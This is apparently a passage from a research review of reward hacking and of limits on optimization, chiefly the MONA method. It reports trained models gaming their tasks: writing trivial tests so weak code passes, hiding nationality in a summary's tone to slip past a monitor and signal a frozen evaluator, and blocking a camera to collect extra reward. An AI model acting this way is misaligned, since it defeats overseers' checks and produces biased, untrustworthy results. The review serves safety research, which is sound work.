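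Every run also included a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. This penalty did not prevent hacking, but Çağatan and Zhao never varied its weight, so we don't know whether a stronger one would have.

They attribute the hacking to poor exploration. The models immediately find a nearby source of reward and never try the better strategy, so training has no examples of it to reinforce. This is almost the opposite of the worry about powerful internal search. Limits measured from the base policy would not have solved the problem, because the untrained models did badly and staying close to them doesn't help. Best-of-n can't select a full lap if no sample contains one.

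### Separating internal search from other causes

None of these experiments isolates internal search as the reason a limit failed. Training a model to reason changes its skills and habits as well as the length of its answers. Extra reasoning effort gives the model more chances to find a hack, but also more chances to recognize that it shouldn't use it. The studies of Sokoban and chess networks identified planning but did not test a safety limit.

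A direct test could hold the total number of candidates at 256 and vary how many the model compares within each sample. In one arrangement, each sample would contain one candidate, and an outer best-of-256 would select among the samples. In the other, each sample would contain 64 candidates, with an outer best-of-4. If the model ranks candidates as the proxy does, both arrangements should produce about the same true reward under the accounting argument. If the hidden selection within samples is weak, the second arrangement should look more like ordinary best-of-4.

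### Limiting how far ahead training looks

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, limit the planning that training rewards instead of the distance from a base policy. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for all the rewards that follow it. Training can therefore reinforce an early step that sets up a later hack, even if no person understands the plan. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", scores each action by

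immediate reward + approval.

Approval is an overseer's estimate, made without seeing the outcome, of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer in advance. With ordinary training, an agent has an incentive to influence all its later states and rewards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes this incentive for everything after the current step.

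The comparison covered three tasks. In the first two, both methods trained the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash with the same reward signals.

| Task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a programming problem, then write code that passes them | Wrote correct but trivial tests, then poor code that passed them | Earned less measured reward but did better on held-out tests |
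| Summarize a loan application without revealing nationality, then decide from the summary | Encoded nationality in the summary's tone | Achieved roughly the best score possible without using nationality |
| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Blocked the camera with one box, then pushed in both | Pushed in one box |

The loan task shows how subtle a hack across two steps can be. Given two applications that differed only in nationality, the trained model described the same finances neutrally for a Welsh applicant and with more doubt for an English one, then used that tone to make its decision. A monitor that penalized any mention of nationality found almost nothing.

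The approval must not depend on outcomes. In one test, Farquhar and colleagues rated each summary by having a frozen copy of a model make the loan decision and checking the result. The hack returned, with the policy learning to signal nationality to the frozen model.

MONA can also reduce performance. If the approval equals an expert's expected future reward, MONA does at least as well as the expert, but it won't learn a good strategy whose value the overseer doesn't recognize. For example, move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. When approval was less accurate in the box task, the agent needed a longer planning horizon to perform well, which made the camera trick more likely. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025 because they thought developers could still detect and correct most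 hacks.

They are sceptical of KL penalties because the distance from the base policy isn't directly related to how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise. They also think it is hard to choose the right fraction and base distribution for a quantilizer. The size of a step in MONA is hard to choose too, because MONA doesn't prevent a hack that fits within one step. In the programming task, for example, a model could still write code that hard-codes the expected answer to each test.

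For a reasoning model, the natural step is a whole reply, including the chain of thought. A comparison of 64 candidates happens within that step, so MONA doesn't restrict it, and the model could use it to find the answer most likely to win the overseer's approval. Developers could rate smaller parts of the reasoning separately. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps small enough that the overseer can evaluate them accurately and the agent can't do unacceptable harm in any one of them. They warn that this requirement may become a severe constraint for strongly superhuman systems, and they don't know how short the steps would need to be.
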